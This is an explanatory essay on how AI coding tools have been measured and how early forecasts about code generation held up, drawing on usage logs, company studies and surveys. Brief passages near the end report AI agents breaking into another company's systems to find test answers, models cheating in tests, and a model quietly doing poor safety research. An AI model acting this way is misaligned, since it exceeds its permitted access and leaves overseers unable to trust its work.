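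Neither score measures whether the code is correct. A wrong discount like the one at Build, with `return price * 0.2` in place of `return price * 0.8`, is valid Python and differs in one character out of 18, so its edit similarity is about 94%. Svyatkovskiy and colleagues defended edit similarity because programmers often accept an approximate suggestion and then edit it.

Programmers accepted about 10% of the suggestions they saw across 150,000 requests. The researchers attributed part of this to typing momentum. People rarely stop after each keystroke to read the suggestion, and often type a few more characters than necessary before accepting it. If the tool displays the same line after three successive keystrokes and the programmer accepts it the third time, the log records three displays and one acceptance, a rate of 33%, even though the line was correct each time.

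A coding assistant can be useful even when users reject most of its suggestions. IntelliCode Compose displayed a suggestion after 9.2% of the characters typed. Users accepted one in ten, or about one for every 109 characters they typed. Accepted suggestions averaged 25 characters, so the tool may have supplied roughly 19% of the text, ignoring anything users later deleted.

### Copilot's reported numbers

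In its early announcements about Copilot, GitHub mostly reported the share of code that came from the tool. In October 2021, four months into the preview, GitHub told Axios that Copilot was suggesting about 30% of newly written code in some programming languages. When Copilot went on general sale in June 2022, GitHub put the share at nearly 40% for popular languages such as Python, counting only files in which Copilot was switched on. In February 2023, it reported an average of 27% across languages for June 2022 and said that the average had since reached 46%, with 61% for Java.

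The two figures for June 2022 can both be correct because they cover different languages. Only the 27% and 46% figures are directly comparable, and they show a rise. Copilot would seem to have become less useful since the preview if the 30% reported then were compared with the 27%, and more useful if it were compared with the 40%.

GitHub also published acceptance rates. In *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), Thomas Dohmke, Marco Iansiti and Greg Richards analyzed records from nearly a million Copilot users and found that users accepted nearly 30% of suggestions, three times the rate for IntelliCode Compose. Copilot had a stronger model and saw more of the project, which probably explains some of the difference, but an acceptance rate also depends on when a tool displays suggestions. If programmers accept 30 of a tool's 100 suggestions, and its makers then hide the 50 least promising,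 of which programmers would have accepted five, the rate rises from 30% to 50%, even though the model is no better and programmers have lost five suggestions they wanted. Svyatkovskiy and colleagues therefore reported how often their tool displayed a suggestion as well as how often people accepted one.

#### What these figures leave out

Programmers often accept a suggestion before reading it closely, so acceptance doesn't show that the code is correct. The faulty and insecure code that participants accepted in Vaithilingam's and Perry's experiments would have raised an acceptance rate. Rejections are just as ambiguous. A programmer may reject a correct line because they wanted to write it differently or had nearly finished typing it.

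Measuring an assistant by its share of the code also rewards length. If an assistant writes ten lines where one call to an existing helper function would have done, its share goes up and the program gets worse.

In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler and other GitHub researchers compared Copilot's logs with a survey of its users. Of the measures they tried, the acceptance rate best predicted how productive people said they were, better than whether the accepted code was still there some time later. The acceptance rate is therefore a reasonable measure of satisfaction, but not of productivity, given that the developers in METR's first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

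GitHub was also reporting on its own product. It chose which figures to publish and how to count them, and outsiders could not inspect the logs. There is no sign that the numbers were false. Microsoft's researchers were in the same position with IntelliCode Compose, yet they published an unflattering rate of 10%.

#### Shares of code and of pull requests in 2026

Agents write code without offering it line by line, so other measures have mostly replaced acceptance rates. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous fall. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reported this figure alongside a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools. The survey's 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code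 they contributed in 2025. The two percentages are not comparable, because Google's is a company's count of its own code and Sonar's is an average of personal estimates. Code that AI "assisted" may also be largely a person's work.

GitHub's figures cover far more projects. More than 40% of the pull requests opened there in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Agents opened 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, called this the default way of writing software on the site, a slight overstatement for a share not much above 40%.

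Judging by these numbers, agents added to other work more than they replaced it. March's total works out to roughly 108 million pull requests, about 90 million of them not started by agents. In September, the number not started by agents was around 150 million. Some of these pull requests will still contain AI-written code, because a person can have an assistant write a change and then submit it themselves.

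A pull request is only a proposal, however. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews research indicating that projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's but merge the accepted ones faster.

### A company that set out to double its output

He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records that researchers seldom get. These included logs of who had used the two main AI tools, Cursor and Claude Code, and how heavily. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. None of the researchers worked for the company.

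The company reached its target. Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

#### How much of the increase came from AI

Comparing AI users with everyone else would give the wrong answer, because the early adopters had been submitting far more pull requests before they adopted anything. The researchers instead compared each developer with their own past, and then subtracted whatever had changed for colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Economists call this method difference in differences. In its simplest form, for proportional changes,

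effect = (users' output after / before) ÷ (colleagues' output after / before).

If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while colleagues go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect is 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25, a gain of 25%. The calculation assumes that the developer's output would have grown by 20% without AI, as the colleagues' did.

By this method, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more, reaching about 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. The rest of the doubling occurred in early 2026 for all developers at once. Better models, automated code reviewers or something unrelated to AI could have caused it, and the data cannot distinguish between these causes. The researchers therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5 and 2.09.

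The lower figure is also uncertain. Two alternative methods, which compare each new user only with colleagues who had not yet started, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues argue that such methods understate an effect that grows with use. That is a fair point, but the evidence still supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

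The amount of use is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Heavy use may have caused the increase, or more productive people may have had more work for the tools to do. The same doubt applies to a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers by Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, which He and colleagues cite. The engineers submitted about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most, but a busy week would increase both AI use and pull requests.

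The study found no clear sign that better models caused the change. AI users did not pull ahead of non-users after any release in the study period, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers regarded as large advances. But by the last release only 36 developers were still working without AI, too few to detect much. Records of this kind become less useful for comparison once nearly everyone uses a tool, because so few non-users remain.

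#### Whether the extra work was real

A target gives people a reason to improve the number without doing more work, for instance by splitting one change into two. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, the additions included many new features and bug fixes, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, which works out to more than ten times as much per pull request.

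The gain was also larger in newer repositories. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in those created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase could be due to chance. METR's first trial, which found a slowdown, had used large, long-established projects.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, which is the result most directly relevant to reliability. If AI had been adding many obvious faults to the product, the company would presumably have undone a larger share of its changes. But this measure only captures a fault if somebody notices it soon and withdraws the change instead of repairing it, so it misses undiscovered security holes. Because each developer was submitting more pull requests, the number of reversals per developer still rose by about 40%.

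At April 2026 usage, bug fixes had grown to 2.6 times their earlier level, while pull requests as a whole had grown to 1.8 times theirs. The researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a fix than with a new feature, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but not against a gradual one. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that open-source projects that adopted Cursor sped up only briefly, while the added complexity lasted.

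#### Who read the code

The largest change was in code review.

| Measure | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests labeled as AI-written | near 0% | about 90% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by software | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. Adjusted for size, AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

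A steady merge rate is good evidence of quality when reviewers are as strict as before, but here they were reading less. Trials with individual programmers may also overstate how much time a company saves. Someone who finishes a task sooner may be passing the checking on to a colleague, and a trial that times only the first person counts that as a saving.

He and colleagues regard their case as close to an upper bound, because the company set no limits on AI spending and had many new projects.

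### From written code to released software

Pull requests are an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect of AI to finished software, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They combined public records with internal Microsoft records, according to Quartz (2026). They matched developers who adopted a tool with comparable developers and compared how the two groups changed.

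Autocomplete of the kind Copilot introduced raised coding activity, measured in commits (saved sets of changes), by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. That 180% increase came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer teaches.

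IT Brew reported that with agents that work alongside the programmer, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

They explain the pattern by the work that people still do between writing code and shipping it. Somebody has to decide what to build, review it, test it with customers and approve its release, and more code cannot stand in for any of that. Economists express how easily one input can replace another as an elasticity of substitution, and Demirer and colleagues estimated it at 0.25 for AI and human effort, which is low. A simplified calculation shows what such a value implies. Let *C* be the amount of coding and *H* the human work around it, both equal to 1 at the start and, for the sake of the example, equally important. With an elasticity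 of 0.25, output is

*Q* = (½ *C*⁻³ + ½ *H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If coding increases by 180% and human work stays the same, *C* is 2.8 and *Q* is about 1.24, a gain of 24%. Even unlimited coding would bring *Q* only to 1.26, so raising output much further would require more or faster human work, or automating that work as well.

Other causes may account for part of the gap. Agents can save their work in many small steps, which would inflate the count of commits. A team can improve a website every day without publishing anything that GitHub counts as a release. Some of the new code may belong to products that had not shipped when the data ended. None of these would explain why people did not use more apps, but app use depends on how much time people have as well as on what programmers produce.

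Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same kind of obstacle in 718 companies. They used 300 million records of code changes, tasks and calendar entries from the engineering analytics company Jellyfish, and compared firms that adopted AI at different times. Assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but only part of that gain carried through to the firms' output. With agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

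That last result is some of the best usage evidence on reliability, because reviewers at hundreds of companies were sending more code back. Agents don't necessarily write worse code than people, since companies may give them vaguer instructions and reviewers may be stricter with code that no colleague wrote. Still, the result fits METR's finding that maintainers would have rejected many changes that passed tests.

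Evidence is mixed on whether people review AI-written code less than other code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organizations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave every contributor equal weight, so it probably came from a few people who submitted many pull requests. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review had fallen for all code, and AI-written changes were as likely as others to get a human review once the researchers allowed for author, month and size.

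### How much work still needs a person

The companies that build the models are among their heaviest users. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research overall, though it had automated some parts with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

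The 88% is consistent with Pichai's 75%. An engineer can direct a change of a hundred lines, write five of them and let AI write the rest. Measured by share of code, that change looks almost fully automated, but in a count of changes it is one that needed a person. Counting changes comes closer to measuring the AI's independence, though it is still coarse, since a sentence of guidance and an afternoon of rewriting both count as human involvement.

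Weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His claim is hard to reconcile with the October finding unless the two cover different periods or AI was a major help without changing the overall pace. The interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but it is more recent.

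Human involvement could be a matter of habit, which can be tested by letting a model do the work alone and grading the result. The research group Epoch AI did this with 11 tasks from its own ordinary work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). This is a test rather than a usage log, and much of it is not programming, but the tasks required the models to gather context and use tools, and the results had to meet the standard Epoch sets for its staff.

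*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that in October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the graders' checklists. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of AI capability. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analyzing a data center.

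Eleven tasks from one small organization can't give a precise success rate, but they do show that a model can earn a high partial score for work an employer wouldn't accept as it stands. When a model satisfies 82% of a checklist, someone must still find and supply the rest.

Hong found that the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and had trouble identifying important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference is a problem in code review, and at the company He and colleagues studied, software was by then reviewing more code than people were.

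## Predictions from 2019–2021 and what happened

Many predictions from 2019–2021 about where code generation would lead can now be checked, but the ones still quoted are a biased sample. The share of them that came true is therefore a poor guide to how well people forecast. Visual Studio Magazine's *Will AI Replace Developers?* (2021) printed about a dozen comments from two discussions of Copilot's launch, on Hacker News and Reddit, which had drawn 1,757 comments between them. A journalist choosing from that many will tend to pick the funny, frightened and confident ones. Later, people mostly repeat the forecasts that came true or failed badly.

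Some statements are also too vague to score. WIRED reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced at Build in May 2021 that "the code writes itself". He was describing a feature that used GPT-3 to suggest spreadsheet-like formulas, from which the user chose one. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, called AI the third revolution in software development and added that there would always be problems for humans to solve, a claim that no evidence could contradict.

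### What researchers expected in 2019

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reduced the selection problem by contacting all 2,652 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2018. They used forecasts from 296 people, most of whom answered in fall 2019, a few months after Deep TabNine's launch. In one milestone, AI would write concise, readable Python code for simple algorithms such as Quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list. It would receive only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of Quicksort at work.

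Eleven researchers estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being met. Their median answer for a 50% chance was ten years, or 2029. Another 23 estimated the chance of success within set periods, with medians of 8% within one year, 40% within five and 70% within ten. The first group's median wait for a 10% chance was five years, but the second group's median chance at five years was 40%. With so few respondents, random variation could explain this difference as easily as the form of the question.

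The 2029 date was several years too late. Codex, announced less than two years after the survey, did not strictly meet the milestone because it received written descriptions instead of examples of sorting. But by 2023 GPT-4 wrote most HumanEval functions correctly, and writing a simple sorting function was no longer hard. The second group did better, since an event given a 40% chance is not very surprising.

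In a similar survey from 2016, researchers who answered in years had also put even odds on this milestone about ten years away, so by that measure it was no closer in 2019. Among those who answered in probabilities, however, the median chance of success within ten years rose from 50% in 2016 to 70% in 2019. The 2019 question was also stricter, because it was about when somebody would have publicly achieved the milestone rather than when a well-funded laboratory could achieve it.

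Forecasts shortened after ChatGPT appeared. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023 and compared their answers with a similar survey from 2022. Across 32 tasks, the date by which researchers gave AI an even chance of success moved one year earlier on average. Because the surveys were a year apart, the expected wait had shrunk by about two years. The researchers gave at least even odds that AI could build a payment-processing site from scratch by 2028, which is still ahead. Agents now complete day-long tasks, which suggests that they could soon build such a site, but it would also have to be secure, and security is their weakest area.

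Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers which occupations would be among the last to be automated, and more answers fell under computing and mathematics than under any other category. AI researchers belong to that category, which may have influenced their answers.

### Nine forecasts scored

The table scores each prediction separately on whether events moved in the predicted direction, whether they did so on time, and whether the forecaster's reason proved correct. A dash means there is nothing definite to score.

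| Forecast | Direction | Timing | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' respondents, 2019: even odds of AI writing simple algorithms in Python by 2029 | Borne out | Wrong, too late | – |
| VentureBeat columnist, 2020: for now, helping developers code is more useful than coding for them | Borne out | Borne out | – |
| Skeptic in a programmers' forum, 2020: general-purpose AI will never manage abstractions, security and integration | Partly borne out | Wrong on integration, otherwise undecided | Partly borne out |
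| Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, 2020: people describe, AI builds and people debug, in 10 to 20 years | Partly borne out | Too cautious for programming | – |
| Sharif Shameem, 2020: more programmers, not fewer | Undecided | – | Undecided |
| Oege de Moor of GitHub, 2021: within a couple of years, coders sketch the architecture and AI fills in the details | Borne out | Wrong, too early | – |
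| Chen and colleagues, 2021: limited economic effect at first, because engineers do much besides write code | Borne out | Borne out so far | Borne out |
| Chen and colleagues, 2021: over-reliance becomes harder to prevent as models improve | Partly borne out | – | Partly borne out |
| Chen and colleagues, 2021: misalignment worsens with scale | Partly borne out | – | Undecided |

### Describing and building

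Chen and Chokshi (2020) discussed GPT-3 on a podcast, *16 Minutes on the News #37*, during the excitement over the model in July 2020. At that time, Buterin said he could see many jobs adopting a workflow of "human describes; AI builds; human debugs" over the next 10 to 20 years. De Moor, who had helped start GitHub's work on Copilot, expected something similar for programmers by about 2023.

Programming changed at a pace between the two. In 2023 Copilot could complete code and chat about it, but GitHub did not release an agent mode until February 2025. By September 2026, agents were writing the first draft of more than 40% of new pull requests on GitHub. Buterin was talking about many kinds of work, though, and most of the period he was talking about is still to come.

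In De Moor's division of labor, people handle the overall design, and one failure from 2026 suggests why that can still matter. The software developer Armin Ronacher let a group of agents decide how to build a version of Python with two new features, virtual threads and lexical scoping. After 35 hours and about four billion tokens, the agents had produced a lot of code but "absolutely nothing of value". This was one ambitious project with deliberately little supervision, so it can't show how often such projects fail.

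Frank Chen, a guest on the podcast, expected two new kinds of paid work within about ten years: choosing good examples to show the model and debugging its output. Choosing examples mattered a lot with GPT-3, which often needed them to recognize the task, but it matters less now that models can follow a plain description. A Copilot user quoted in *Conversational Programming* (2021) came closer to describing how people use agents, suggesting that engineering might now be "equal parts coding and teaching ability".

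### The doubters

The VentureBeat columnist used the phrase "not terribly practical" but limited the preference for completion to "at least right now" and expected many more practical uses soon. GitHub's experience supported that preference, since completion was the design that worked for Copilot and remained its main use for several years.

The columnist was less perceptive about where better code completion would come from, and planned to follow Microsoft's IntelliCode. Copilot instead used the kind of large OpenAI model that had written whole functions at Build, so the same technology was used both to help programmers and to write code for them.

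In *Did anyone see the OpenAI code generation demo*, a forum discussion from the week of Microsoft Build 2020, a skeptic predicted that AI would never handle abstractions, security and integration well unless somebody narrowed its scope. The skeptic also said that generating Python would not help with many things, including version control, infrastructure and package management.

The skeptic was wrong about the surrounding tools, because agents now run programs, use version control and submit their own changes. The outcome for abstractions is less clear, since even the best model fell short of maintainers' standards on about half of the FrontierCode benchmark. The skeptic has been right about security so far, since even the best agent wrote code that both worked and was secure for only a quarter of a set of risky tasks. A forecast of "never" cannot yet be confirmed, but improvement on all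 three since 2020 makes it look unlikely to hold.

The skeptic argued that a short request leaves some of the necessary information in the programmer's head, and that reason has held up better. Agents can now find some of this information by reading the project, but they still did worst on security flaws that depended on an unwritten rule. A defender of the demonstration replied that a model as good with language as GPT should be able to work with a programmer's own abstractions. Agents now do this routinely when they call a project's existing functions.

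A commenter quoted by Visual Studio Magazine compared Copilot to self-driving cars. The commenter wrote that AI had replaced no drivers about 15 years after the first big robot-car contests, because the last 10% of the problem was the hardest. Similarly, an AI might write perfect Python but not know how to upgrade a server that was running out of memory. This was a fair warning about full automation, as most code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person's involvement in October 2026. But the comparison was misleading about usefulness, because a car that handles 90% of a journey still needs someone in the driver's seat throughout, while a programmer can hand over one task and keep the rest.

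### The Codex paper's warnings

Chen and colleagues' forecasts were more careful than most, partly because they depended on how capable models became instead of on dates. This also makes them harder to prove wrong.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" (2021) warned that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves, might become harder to guard against as models improved. Human review did fall at the company that doubled its output, but the share of changes it had to undo did not rise, so the extra trust may have been deserved. Perry's experiment is better evidence of misplaced trust, because participants with an assistant felt more confident about answers that were, if anything, less secure. It tested a single early model, so it cannot show whether the problem grows as models improve.

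**Misalignment.** In the 2021 experiments, when prompts contained buggy code, the gap between the code that models wrote and the code they were capable of writing was wider for larger models. The researchers expected this gap to persist, and probably to widen, if developers scaled up the models, data and training time. They thought misalignment was unlikely to cause serious harm in the models of the day but more likely to do so in later ones.

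The forecast about harm has held up. Codex could only suggest bad code, whereas in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems to look for test answers. The forecast that misalignment would grow with scale is harder to judge, because it concerned models trained to predict the next token, and developers have since added other kinds of training, some of them meant to make models do what users want. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, cheated least of the 20 models in Gray Swan's tests, contrary to a simple upward trend, but the added training means this result does not test the original forecast.

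The researchers also warned that a capable model trained to win users' approval might write code that looked good on careful inspection but did something harmful. In the closest case so far, GPT-6 Astra did poor work on some safety research without disclosing it, which is different from hiding harmful behavior in code that appears sound.

The researchers also said that developers might train future models to write more secure code than the average programmer, though they considered this far from certain. The question is still open because the main security tests of agents have not given people the same tasks.

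**Economic effects.** The paper expected Codex to reduce the cost of software somewhat, but noted that engineers also confer with colleagues, write design specifications and upgrade existing systems. Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. If coding takes up a fraction *f* of the working day and AI makes it *s* times as fast, total output rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*).

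If coding takes 30% of a developer's day, making it three times as fast raises output by 25%, and making it instant would raise output by only 43%. Demirer and colleagues later found this kind of gap between coding activity and releases.

The limit applies only while AI does not speed up the rest of the job. Software now also reviews code, and a tool that speeds up every part of the work does not face this limit. Chen and colleagues allowed for larger effects over a longer period but gave no date.

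### More programmers or fewer

Shameem told Business Insider that GPT-3 would "increase the number of programmers in the world", arguing that building AI applications would take more of them. Some of the Copilot commenters agreed for a more general reason. One wrote that every earlier gain in productivity had led people to want more software, and that "there's no limit to our wants".

Another commenter began to make the same case using secretaries, who became more productive with email and online calendars. The commenter then realized that the example failed because those tools also let everyone else manage their own calendars, and concluded that one programmer would do the work of ten and then of a hundred, while ordinary businesspeople would generate the rest of the code they needed.

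The disagreement is about how much more software people want when it becomes cheaper. If AI doubles what each programmer can produce, the number of programmers grows only if demand for software more than doubles. There is little evidence on demand. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total app use, which suggests that consumers don't want unlimited amounts of software. Companies may still want far more software for their own use.

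The answer also depends on who counts as a programmer. One commenter quoted by Visual Studio Magazine joked that nobody's mother-in-law would start "knocking out web apps" with Copilot. That was true in 2021, when Copilot was of little use to anyone who couldn't read code. People can now describe an app and accept the code without reading it, although it may well be insecure. Shameem wanted to make this possible for people without technical training. If they count as programmers, the forecast is probably right. The forecast is undecided for professional programmers, and so is another commenter's guess that AI could start to replace them "in 20 years", or around 2041.

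### Who would run the tests

Hardly any of the surviving forecasts describe a system that runs its own code, reads the error messages and tries again. In Buterin's forecast, people still did the debugging. The forum skeptic asked how anyone would choose among several candidate programs, and nobody in the discussion suggested running them. A programmer discussing Copilot's launch joked that AI would automate the boring work and leave people the awful job of writing tests to check it, but agents now write many of those tests too.

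Chen and colleagues came close to the idea of a model that corrects its code after a failure. They observed that programming usually involves repeated attempts and bug fixes, and they approximated this by generating many samples and keeping one that passed the tests. But their model could not use one failed attempt to improve the next.

In the Hacker News discussion of Copilot, a few people foresaw how such systems might be trained. One proposed that an AI could learn to write code the way AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, had learned to play, by making many attempts and receiving a score for each. Another pointed out that training with a compiler and a processor is much faster and cheaper than training robots in the physical world. OpenAI later used essentially this approach, called reinforcement learning, to train its coding agent.

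A third participant objected that Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, while a programmer's goal keeps changing and is only partly available to the tool. Training of this kind would need an extremely good specification from a person, because nobody could read and judge all the attempts. Developers avoided much of this problem by training on tasks that already had tests, but the objection still applies to work whose goal nobody has written down.
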